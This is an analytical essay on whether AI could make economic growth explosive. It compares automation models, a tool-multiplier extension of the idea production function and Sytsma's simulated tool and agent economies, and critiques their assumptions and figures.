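The slow simulation is closer to explosive growth than one would guess from its growth rates. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas with a single number. Like the product of the two brackets above, it must exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year if the population grew by 1 percent a year, though the transition would be extremely slow. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in their approximate formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the slow simulation's number to 1.3, above the threshold.

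Jones and Tonetti disagree with their critics mainly about speed. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement with economists largely to economists' belief in weak links. In a July 2026 post, Bayesian Investor, who expects earlier automation than Jones does, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, compared with 9.6 percent in the March version, so Jones and Tonetti may have revised their figures upwards.

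If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, they will take over half of them in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent, this would take 17 years. Doing it in five years would require a rate of about 14 percent. Jones and Tonetti take the starting rates for both simulations from the past, so neither is close to 14 percent. The simulations are therefore weak evidence against a much faster transition, but no industry in their data has automated that fast.

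### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. Restrepo instead distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from accessory work, which can stay at the same level without holding the economy back. "Accessory" is the term in his July 2025 draft, and he later changed it to "supplementary". His possible examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and making decisions. Accessory work might include the arts, hospitality and the work of judges.

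On this view, growth could continue even if people kept doing accessory work, such as running hotels and courts, as long as machines did all the bottleneck work. Restrepo stresses that his examples are only illustrative, since the boundary between the two kinds of work will depend on what people want and how the economy produces it. But if decision-making is a bottleneck, the existence of accessory work gives little support to the claim that tools would be enough, because tools leave decisions to people.

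Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work without human input or guidance, given enough computing power. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as the supply of compute. If AI also does the science, output grows 1 + 1/(1−φ) times as fast as compute. If 1−φ is 3 and compute grows 22.5 percent a year, output would eventually grow 30 percent a year.

Unlike many other modellers, Restrepo finds that replacing labour with AI does not lead to infinite output at a finite date. This is because he takes the growth of compute as given, so a richer economy does not build computers any faster. In Trammell and Korinek's models, extra output pays for extra machines, and growth becomes superexponential if machines can do all the work in both production and research, unless natural resources run short. Restrepo's result therefore applies if something outside the model sets the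 pace of computer building, but it is not evidence that anything would.

### Starting with AI research

AI developers could begin by automating their own research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the software again without waiting for a new factory. Suppose AI does all the software research, the number of chips is fixed, and β is 1. If the ratio β/(1−φ) for software is 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinite efficiency in less than five years. If the ratio is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

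Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors. Advances in one sector help research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit.

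The 5 percent is compatible with the 75 percent threshold because that threshold is calculated by treating all research alike and using the steep diminishing returns estimated for the whole economy. Returns in software appear to diminish much more slowly. The simulation also requires AI to do all the software research, so it does not show that a little automation everywhere would be enough.

Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of automation, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, and that speed is disputed. Data could be another constraint. If better AI needs data that only real economic activity generates, software research would slow to the pace of the wider economy long before efficiency became infinite.

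Economists have not settled whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to start such a process, partly because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point in introducing a paper of the same name by nine economists, which uses simple models to study how AI may speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wants to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow even faster. Evidence that AI helps its developers would not answer that question, because the feedback could still die out. With a ratio of a third, as in the economy at large, it would multiply each gain in technology by one and a half and then stop.

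The wider economy shows no sign of an explosion either. Trammell and Korinek report that extending William Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 still shows no rise in the growth rate and no surge in information technology's share of capital. But if an explosion began with AI research, these figures might barely change until shortly before growth took off, so they are weak evidence against one.

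## Whether tools alone could make growth explosive

Growth explodes in the models above because machines take over work that people used to do, in production, research or both. Tools might instead make growth explosive by continually multiplying what each person can do, even if the number of people stays the same. In a growth model, a thousand people whose tools make them a thousand times as productive count the same as a million people without tools. If the multiplier rose fast enough for long enough, growth could explode without AI replacing anyone.

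Tools for human workers would have the most effect in research, because everyone can use a new idea at once. Jones estimates in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that only one or two people in every thousand do research. Tools that transformed the work of this small group could raise output everywhere.

### The tool multiplier

In the idea production function, research effort R now becomes T × L:

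Ȧ = λ × (T × L)^β × A^φ

L is the number of human researchers. T is the tool multiplier, the number of researchers with today's tools who would match one researcher with the new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

Ȧ/A = λ × (T × L)^β / A^(1−φ)

Better tools raise the numerator of the fraction, but the denominator also rises as technology advances, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up only while the numerator rises faster.

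The exponent 1−φ determines how quickly the bottom rises. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on it, comparing research effort with results in many fields. An earlier version (2017) gives the details for the whole American economy. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, yet productivity grew no faster, and the same effort now produces about one forty-first as much growth. This implies a 1−φ of 3.4. Jones rounds it to about 3, and the ratio that Erdil and Besiroglu take from the published version implies 3.1. These estimates assume that β is 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles the flow of new ideas.

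The equation gives three cases, depending on how T behaves. These cases are an original extension of the standard model rather than a published result, though the literature contains similar results. In the examples, β is 1, 1−φ is 3, the number of researchers is fixed, and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year. Unless stated otherwise, output rises in proportion to technology.

### Tools that improve once

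Suppose a new tool makes every researcher ten times as productive and then never improves. Technology's growth rate jumps from 1 to 10 percent a year, but the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner. The rate falls to 2.5 percent after 10 years and is back to 1 percent after 30. Long-run growth is therefore no higher, although the level of technology eventually settles at T^(β/(1−φ)) times what it would have been without the tool, which here is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2 times.

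Jones reaches the same conclusion about education. If each year of study makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and everyone studies for 20 years, researchers' productivity rises by a fixed amount, which cannot keep growth going. He also calculates that if talent from China, India and other developing countries multiplied the world's researchers by seven, incomes would eventually be about 1.9 times as high. In the equation, a tool that made the present researchers seven times as productive would have the same effect.

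A one-off improvement could still cause a burst of explosive growth if it were large enough. It would have to make researchers about 8,700 times as productive to raise technology as much in ten years as growth of 30 percent a year would. The figure drops to about 630 if each 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1.5 percent, as it eventually does when machines do a third of production tasks and investment keeps up.

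### Tools that improve at a steady rate

If T grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at β/(1−φ) times that rate, which here is one third. The tools make growth faster, but it remains exponential. It could be explosive if T grew fast enough.

Tools would have to improve very quickly to make growth explosive. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the American economy must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at its usual rate. Until now it has done so largely by employing more researchers, but according to Jones, growth in American research employment slowed from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent a year afterwards. If research employment stopped growing, tools that doubled researchers' productivity every 13 years would only keep growth at its present rate. For technology to grow by 30 percent a year, T would have to rise by a factor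 of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, every year, doubling every 10 or 11 months. With the stronger response of output to technology, doubling every 16 months would be enough.

The computing capacity available for AI already grows about this fast. If researchers' productivity rose in proportion to the computing power behind their tools, economic growth could become explosive without more researchers.

The history of computing is evidence against that proportionality. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, and researchers in every field used the resulting computers. Jones points out that lasers, laboratories and the internet also improved enormously over the past hundred years, while American growth did not rise. He acknowledges that growth might have slowed without these tools. Better tools may therefore have helped a great deal, but researchers'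 productivity did not grow nearly as fast as their computers improved.

Tools could also raise output directly by making the people who produce goods and services more productive, which avoids the problem that ideas get harder to find. If tools made every hour of work in the economy count for 30 percent more each year, output would eventually grow by 30 percent a year, because investment in machines would keep pace. But the gains would have to come in all essential work, including building, nursing and cleaning, where answers to questions save workers little time. If they came only in office work, the other tasks would limit growth.

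### Tools that improve with technology

The most favourable case for tools is one in which better technology makes better tools, and better tools speed up the search for better technology. Suppose T = A^γ, so that a 1 percent improvement in technology makes tools γ percent better. Putting this into the equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to

A^(βγ − (1−φ))

If the exponent is positive, each advance makes the next one come faster, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponent is positive when φ + βγ > 1. If β is 1 and 1−φ is 3, γ must be above 3, so each 1 percent improvement in technology has to make tools more than 3 percent better.

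| Improvement in tools per 1 percent of technology (γ) | Growth of technology after 30 years | Years until technology grows 30 percent a year | Tool multiplier at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 percent | never | – |
| 2 | 0.8 percent | never | – |
| 3 | 1 percent | never | – |
| 4 | 1.4 percent | 97 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 10 percent | 32 | 900 |
| 13 | infinite before then | 10 | 83 |

A γ of 4 is enough for explosive growth, but nobody would notice the explosion for several decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development alone, comparing how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. It similarly finds that progress can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. It also finds that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, as it would be if tools improved at a steady but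 very high rate.

The closest published model to this case, by Jones, helps in judging whether a γ above 3 is plausible. In it, machines do a share of research tasks, and the economy buys more machines as it gets richer. Growth explodes once that share reaches 1−φ. Jones's example sets 1−φ at two thirds, so automating two thirds of research tasks is enough. But the economy-wide estimate of 1−φ is 3, and the condition cannot be met at that value because a share cannot exceed 1. Buying more research machines as the economy grows is equivalent to a γ of at most 1, so a γ above 3 would have to come mostly from machines getting better.

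The threshold is also higher than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues' estimate comes from a period when researchers' tools were constantly improving, so it already includes whatever those tools contributed. AI tools would have to make researchers more than 3 percent more productive for each 1 percent improvement in technology, in addition to the gains that earlier kinds of tools keep providing.

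*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) also adds an AI term to its model of knowledge production and finds that more effective AI permanently raises growth. However, that term represents AI that generates and tests ideas with little or no human supervision, so the result does not apply to tools.

### Fields where the threshold is lower

The economy-wide figure covers fields that differ widely. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1−φ is between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields but only 0.2 for the density of computer chips. If each 1 percent improvement in chips made chip designers' tools 0.3 percent better, over and above past gains, chip density could in principle grow explosively.

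AI software lies somewhere between chips and the economy as a whole. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite an estimate that software doubles 1.2 times when the total research effort put into it doubles, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The inverse of this ratio gives a threshold for γ of about 0.8, with a range from 0.3 to 2.5. They study AI that has replaced human researchers, but the ratio measures how quickly returns to research effort diminish, whoever supplies the effort. The case for explosive progress with tools is therefore strongest in AI research itself.

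It is unclear whether AI improves its developers' work by that much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of each feedback loop through which better AI leads to still better AI, by multiplying the strengths of the loop's links. This rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. According to METR's account of the paper, the least certain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to what γ measures. METR calls the paper's estimates very loose and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

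Explosive progress in AI software might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. Even if its answers became excellent in every field, people would still have to put them to use.

### A perfect oracle

An oracle that instantly answered any question without errors of reasoning would mark the upper limit of what tools that only answer questions can achieve if the rest of research stays as it is. It could work out everything that follows from what people have recorded, but it could not provide the result of an experiment that nobody has run. People would still choose the questions, run the experiments and build whatever the answers describe.

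Suppose researchers spend 90 percent of their time on things the oracle could do for them, such as reading, calculating and designing experiments. The oracle reduces that time to nothing, but the other 10 percent takes as long as before. Each researcher then gets through ten times as much work, so T is 10. If the oracle's predecessors had already raised T to 9, perfecting them would add only another 11 percent. Because T cannot exceed 10, γ falls towards zero however much technology improves, and tools that improve with technology end up having the same effect as tools that improve once.

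A ceiling of this kind greatly reduces growth. With γ at 6 and no ceiling, annual technology growth reaches 30 percent after 32 years, when T is 900. If T follows the same path but cannot exceed 10, growth peaks at about 3 percent a year after 23 years and then declines. With a multiplier of 900, a researcher would have less than three minutes to choose the question, run the experiment and put the result to use in a project that now takes a 40-hour week.

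The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) behaves similarly. It separates AI's progress in doing the same tasks with less computing power from its progress in becoming able to do more tasks. If the first is fast but the second is too slow, the tasks that only people can do account for more and more of the effective cost of research, and eventually limit how fast it can go. A better oracle is mainly progress of the first kind, because it answers faster and more reliably but leaves people the same tasks.

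The oracle would leave more work for people in some fields than in others. A mathematician could get a proof of any provable theorem at once and would only need to decide what to ask and understand the answer, while a drug researcher would still have to wait to see whether patients got better or worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. That forecast is for AI that can replace human researchers, so slow experiments would hold back agents too, but research with an oracle would also have to wait for people to run the experiments.

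### What would keep the multiplier rising

The oracle calculation assumes that the human steps stay the same. This is its weakest point, because an oracle that could answer any question could also tell people how to reorganise their work.

The oracle could also prevent wasted experiments. If nine in ten experiments now fail and the oracle could predict every failure, the same laboratories would produce ten times as many useful results. Together with the tenfold saving in the earlier example, that would raise T to 100. But this gain would happen only once, because there would be no failures left to avoid.

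Better answers might also make experiments unnecessary. If a simulation predicts how an aircraft wing will behave, engineers need fewer wind-tunnel tests, and with a good enough simulation they might need none. Answers and experiments would then be gross substitutes, with σ above 1, and experiments would impose no ceiling. This seems most likely where scientists already know the underlying laws and lack only the ability to calculate their consequences, and least likely where the laws or relevant facts are unknown, as in much of medicine.

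A third possibility is that the oracle designs machines to do the human steps. People could build laboratories that carry out thousands of experiments on a single instruction, and use the results to design better laboratories. The ceiling on T would keep rising as the human share of the work shrank. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and that finding would then apply. But growth would be fast because machines replaced labour, and the oracle would help people invent those machines.

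Finally, people could ask bigger questions. A chemist might start by asking whether a particular catalyst will work, later ask for the best catalyst, and eventually ask for a complete design for a fertiliser plant that uses half the energy. Each question takes about as long to ask, but its answer contains more of the work. For technology to grow by 30 percent a year with the same number of people, the progress produced by each hour of human work would have to more than double every year. After ten years, an hour would have to produce about 2,600 times as much as it does today. This is consistent with the idea production function, but people would have less and less time to examine each part of what they approve.

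None of these changes would help much if thinking is already a small part of what limits research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing about AI in general, raise the possibility that human scientists are already close to the limits set by things other than intelligence. Extra intelligence would then add little, and every feedback loop would be weaker.

### Evidence from a laboratory trial

One experiment measured how much AI answers help people who must do the physical work themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could search the internet and watch videos. One could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, which had scored better than experts on some tests of biological knowledge. Over eight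 weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and copying pieces of DNA, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI did so, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a considerable effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

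AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Its advantage disappeared in the DNA-copying task, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A perfect oracle would remove those errors but would not supply the manual skill the work required. Participants in both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone else do the work, as their most useful resource.

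The trial measured how often novices succeeded at known procedures, so its results can't be read directly as values of T for researchers looking for new ideas. As an indication of scale, though, a one-off multiplier of 1.4 for all the world's researchers would eventually raise technology by about 12 percent, and one of 2.6 would raise it by about 38 percent. Experienced scientists might gain more than the novices, since they already have the manual skills and could spot a wrong answer, or less, since they already know much of what the models told the novices. Newer models may also give far better answers than those of mid-2025. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how high T could go, but it shows that a model can do very well on tests of knowledge without making its users much better at laboratory work.

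## A simulated tool economy against a simulated agent economy

In most growth models, machines either replace workers or leave them in place. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, simulates both cases in one model. In the tool economy, AI only assists people. In the agent economy, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and investment in computers increases the number of agents. The agent economy grows almost three times as fast as the tool economy on average, but far more slowly than 30 percent a year.

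Both economies start from the same position in 2025 and run until 2045. Sytsma presents them as the two extremes of a range of outcomes, and expects the real economy to mix tools and agents.

### How the model works

Output in the tool economy is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

K, L and A still stand for capital, human workers and technology, and the weight of capital, α, is 0.35. AI tools do not appear in this equation, so they raise output only by helping researchers improve A. A tool that saved a nurse or a builder time would not directly raise output.

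In the agent economy, N agents join the human workforce:

Y = K^α × [A × (L + ω × N)]^(1−α)

One agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. At the top of this range, an agent works roughly twice as fast as an employee and around the clock, which is about four times an employee's hours. The equation adds agents to people, so the two are perfect substitutes in the model.

Both economies use the idea production function Ȧ = λ × R^β × A^φ, with β at 1. They differ in research effort R:

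- Tool economy: R = (1 + p) × H
- Agent economy: R = H + q × M

H is the number of human researchers and M is the number of agents doing research. Tools add a fraction p to each researcher's output, so the tool multiplier T is 1 + p. Each research agent produces as much research as q human researchers.

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ × C

The economy spends a fixed share of output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year. Each unit of hardware supports χ agents. After a "takeoff" year, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. In Sytsma's example formula, χ is multiplied by the ratio of the 2025 price to the current price, raised to the power η. He calls this rise self-replication because he reasons that advanced agents could help build more agents. By 2045 hardware costs about a twenty-sixth of its 2025 price, so χ is 26 times its original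 value if η is 1, but only 1.4 times if η is 0.1.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The main ranges were:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Increase in a researcher's output from AI tools (p) | 10 to 90 percent |
| Workers that one agent equals in production (ω) | 1 to 10 |
| Researchers that one agent equals in research (q) | 1 to 20 |
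| Share of output invested in computing hardware | 0.3 to 10 percent |
| Agents per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Strength of self-replication (η) | 0.1 to 1 |

His text differs from his table in places. At one point the text limits q to 10, and it gives the rate at which hardware wears out as 10 percent a year, while the table gives 15 percent. He calls the evidence for the range of p limited, and the ranges for the agents' abilities and numbers highly speculative or pure speculation.

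### What the simulations found

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Mean output in 2045 (tools = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 | – |
| Tools | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agents | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 | 3.55 |

A few extreme simulations raise the averages for agents. In some simulations, the agent economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the tool economy, and the average ratio is 3.55. If the agent economy grew at its median rate of 4.6 percent for 20 years and the tool economy grew at 2 percent, the agent economy would end up about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma also gives the average ratio as "nearly four times" in his abstract and as about three times elsewhere.

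In about 2 percent of simulations, the agent economy grows slightly more slowly than the tool economy, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when agents are few and not much better than people. In the research equations, human researchers in the agent economy have no tools, so when there are hardly any agents, those researchers discover less than the ones in the tool economy. A real economy with agents would have tools too.

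Sytsma used a statistical method called a random forest to find which quantities best predict the gap in growth between the two economies. The number of agents per unit of hardware, χ, mattered most. The share of output invested in hardware and the agents' research ability also mattered. The largest possible χ is a thousand times the smallest, so the averages depend heavily on how the simulations are spread across that range. If every value were equally likely, nine in ten simulations would have a χ above 0.001. If every power of ten were equally likely, only one in three would. Sytsma does not specify which he used.

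### How the assumptions hold tools back

Sytsma acknowledges that the agent economy's advantage is unsurprising, because he defines the tool economy as one that population growth holds back. In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, another 2025 simulation, AI that collaborates with people raises output by 23 to 24 percent over 20 periods, and AI that produces independently raises both output and its growth rate by much more. This gives Sytsma's result little independent support, because the second simulation also treats independent AI as an extra producer, which makes its result likely from the start.

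The limit on p matters more than the limit on population. The simulated tools make researchers 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive in 2025 and never improve after that, so they can only raise growth temporarily. Sytsma bases this range on evidence that existing AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent in various occupations, but his agents match or exceed people at everything. The simulations therefore compare narrow AI with general AI as well as tools with agents. A fair test of autonomy would use equally capable AI in both economies and let people make the decisions in one of them.

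A higher limit on the tool multiplier could close the gap between the two economies without any agents. The following figures are new calculations from the model's equations, not results from the 1,000 simulations. If tools made researchers five times as productive from 2025 onwards, the tool economy would grow by about 4.5 percent a year, close to the agent economy's median. If they made researchers ten times as productive, like the perfect oracle in the earlier example, it would grow by about 7 percent a year, which is more than the agent economy's mean but still not close to explosive.

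Even a multiplier within the range should have raised output more than the table suggests. Under the same equations, making researchers 1.5 times as productive would raise output in 2045 by about 8 percent, but the average gain in the simulations is 3 percent. One possible reason is that Sytsma sets the initial rate of technological progress to include whatever help AI already gives.

He notes that the extra 0.2 percentage points of growth from tools is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 points over a decade. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Acemoglu combined evidence on which tasks generative AI can affect with estimates of how much it saves on them. This method is reasonable for forecasting the next ten years, but it does not measure how much the best possible tools could add.

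Other models allow for cases between the two extremes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has built a framework for projecting growth and employment up to 2030. One of its variables is how much AI automates work instead of assisting workers. Such a model could represent an economy where agents do some jobs and people with tools do the rest, as is already happening.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

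The calculations above are generous to tools in one respect. Sytsma sets φ at 0.45 and credits the figure to Bloom and colleagues, but he describes φ inconsistently. In his printed equation, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate if φ is 1. But he says this happens when φ is 0, and that any positive φ means diminishing returns. He may have intended 0.45 to describe how quickly the growth rate of technology falls as knowledge accumulates, which would make φ 0.55 in the printed equation. Either value reproduces the 1.1 percent annual growth in technology that he reports without AI.

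On both readings, ideas get harder to find much more slowly than the evidence suggests. The exponent 1−φ is 0.55 or 0.45, compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole American economy. None of their estimates for particular crops, computer chips and groups of firms falls between 0.2 and 0.9. Permanently raising research effort tenfold would eventually make technology 66 times better with an exponent of 0.55, but only about twice as good with an exponent of 3.4.

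Over 20 years the effect is smaller but still large. With 1−φ at 3.4, tools that made researchers ten times as productive would bring growth of about 3.5 percent a year instead of 7. Agents would also lose some of their advantage, since part of their effect on output comes through research, but they would still add to the production workforce.

### Why agents do not usually bring explosive growth

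Mean growth in the agent economy is 5.8 percent a year, about a fifth of the explosive rate. In this model, fully autonomous AI that equals or exceeds human workers makes growth explosive by 2045 only if it is also cheap to run and the economy invests heavily in hardware.

The simulated agents need far more computing than the human brain. Sytsma measures hardware in petaFLOP-days, the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second. On his figures, an AI as efficient as the brain would use about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day for each day's work. At the most favourable value of χ, an agent needs 100 petaFLOP-days, around 400 times as much. Self-replication at its strongest would reduce this to about 16 times as much by 2045. Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that growth could be explosive even with no improvement in technology, assumed AI as efficient as the brain.

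Recent evidence suggests that agents could become cheaper much faster than in the simulations, where the cost of an agent falls by at most 28 percent a year. According to *Economic impact of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI memory chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

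Those agents would not all match human workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* separates the number of AI workers that hardware can run from how close AI is to fully replacing people. A model that becomes 13 times cheaper at a school mathematics test may be no closer to managing a building site. The figures therefore support a higher χ only if AI of the required ability becomes cheaper at a similar pace.

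AI investment was in the lower part of the model's range in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks has doubled as a share of national output, to 1.4 percent. Sytsma compares spending 10 percent, the most the simulations allow, to a wartime effort.

The simulations also stop after 20 years. Once agents greatly outnumber people, growth would become superexponential unless natural resources ran short, as in Trammell and Korinek's models. That transition is unfinished in most of the simulations, so the average of 5.8 percent does not show that growth would remain moderate after 2045.

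### The threshold at 90 percent

Some simulated economies approach or reach explosive growth. Sytsma groups them by the share of researchers who are agents. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly higher than with tools. When they make up more than 90 percent, his paper gives the advantage by 2045 as above 30 percentage points in the main discussion of the results, 25 or more in the key findings and above 15 in the introduction. The tool economy grows by about 2 percent a year, so only the highest of these figures would clearly make growth explosive.

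He concludes from this pattern that partial adoption of research agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits. Much of the threshold comes from measuring agents as a share, which weakens that conclusion. A share of 50 percent means one agent for each human researcher, 90 percent means nine, and 99 percent means 99. If the number of agents rises steadily, their share nears 100 percent long before adding more stops making a difference. The economies above 90 percent also tend to have the most agents producing goods and services, which would make them grow fast whatever happened in research.

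Sytsma attributes the threshold to the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the economies above 90 percent, technological progress slows until about 2040, then recovers once there are enough agents to outweigh this difficulty. By 2045 technology is about four times as good as in 2025 and is improving 1.4 times as fast as it did initially. These figures conflict if the initial rate is the 0.9 percent a year he starts the model with. Technology would have to improve by about 7 percent a year on average to become four times as good in 20 years, but 1.4 times 0.9 percent is only about 1.3 percent.

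### What perfect substitution and a smooth transition leave out

Growth with agents could also be lower than the simulations suggest if agents and people were gross complements, because a shortage of human workers would then hold back the agent economy as well. Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much lower in that case, and cites studies in which current AI complements workers. Those studies don't settle whether agents would be gross complements to people, since AI that could replace workers may also make them more productive.

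Setting β at 1 similarly assumes that a million agents discover ideas a million times as fast as one. Epoch AI warns that progress might be limited by how well people or AI systems can divide research among millions of virtual researchers, coordinate them and combine the results.

The model also assumes that agents are safe, that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other activities, and that neither war nor political opposition interrupts the process. It sets no explicit limit on energy, although Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, almost four times the 2022 level. Sytsma's later primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), explains that AI may take a long time to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. A similar delay would matter a great deal in a simulation that ends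 after 20 years.

### The value of choosing tools or agents

Sytsma also calculates how large the other benefits of tools, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the output lost by giving up agents. He adds up each simulated economy's output to 2045, counting each later year for less at a discount rate of 8 percent. He then converts the uncertain totals into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total that a planner would consider just as good:

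CE = (average of Y^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

Here Y is the discounted total in one simulation, and γ measures the planner's dislike of risk. When γ is 1, the formula uses logarithms instead. The increase in output that tools would need is the agent economy's certainty equivalent divided by the tool economy's, minus 1. His printed formula inverts this ratio, but his results are consistent with the correct version.

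At a γ of 0.5, the tool economy would need 23 percent more output, worth 2.8 times 2025 output. At a γ of 10, it would need only 10 percent more, worth 1.2 times 2025 output. Planners with a higher γ are more cautious and give little weight to a small chance of enormous wealth. They require less extra output because much of the agent economy's advantage comes from a few simulations with extreme growth.

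These amounts are small compared with the possible loss from a disaster, which the simulations leave out. At a γ of 0.5, a 10 percent chance that agents would destroy all output from the start would cancel their advantage. If γ is 1 or more, any chance of that outcome would outweigh even the largest gain, because zero output is infinitely bad under the formula. But the amounts cover only output before 2045. When Sytsma assumes that the difference in growth continues after that, the benefits tools would need rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output.

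He also estimates the value of reaching takeoff a year earlier. His median estimate is 70 percent of one year's output at a 5 percent discount rate, 60 percent at 8 percent and 40 percent at 12 percent, though his text gives the highest figure as 80 percent. At the 8 percent rate, each month is worth about 5 percent of annual output, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. His lowest estimate of the value of the choice between tools and agents is 1.2 times annual output, so he concludes that a safety measure that delayed agents by more than 24 months would cost more than this.

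The estimate exaggerates what earlier self-replication is worth. For every year from just before takeoff until 2044, Sytsma calculates how much output rises by the following year, then adds up the discounted increases. This measures the value of moving the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without AI. At the 8 percent discount rate, the same method gives almost 20 percent of annual output for an economy without AI that grows by 1.8 percent a year. Subtracting this leaves about 40 percent for AI.

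Even that is probably too high for self-replication alone. In the formula for χ, an earlier takeoff lets each unit of hardware support more agents during the extra year but does not change χ afterwards. The only lasting gain would be what the economy built or discovered with those additional agents.

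## Whether replacing labour requires planning and goals

Sytsma calls the machines in his faster-growing economy "agents", but his equations include only how many there are and how much work each one does. Machines that followed fixed instructions would produce the same growth in his model if they did the same work. The other growth models also have no variable for planning or goals. Jones and Tonetti's machines take over tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workers each do one person's job, and Restrepo's AI can do all valuable work.

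Hadfield and Koh observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that economists have mostly treated AI as a tool that firms use in production. Meanwhile, AI developers have increasingly tried to build systems that make and carry out plans. The growth models require machines that finish work without people, but they don't specify what other properties those machines must have.

### Autonomy, planning and goals

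The word "agent" tends to combine three properties:

- Autonomy: the system finishes its work without taking up human time.
- Planning: the system works out a series of steps and can change the later ones if the earlier ones go wrong.
- Lasting goals: the system keeps trying to bring about some state of the world after a task is over, and chooses new tasks for that purpose.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing, but its goal lasts only until the game ends. An agent likewise needs a goal for its current task, but not one that lasts beyond it.

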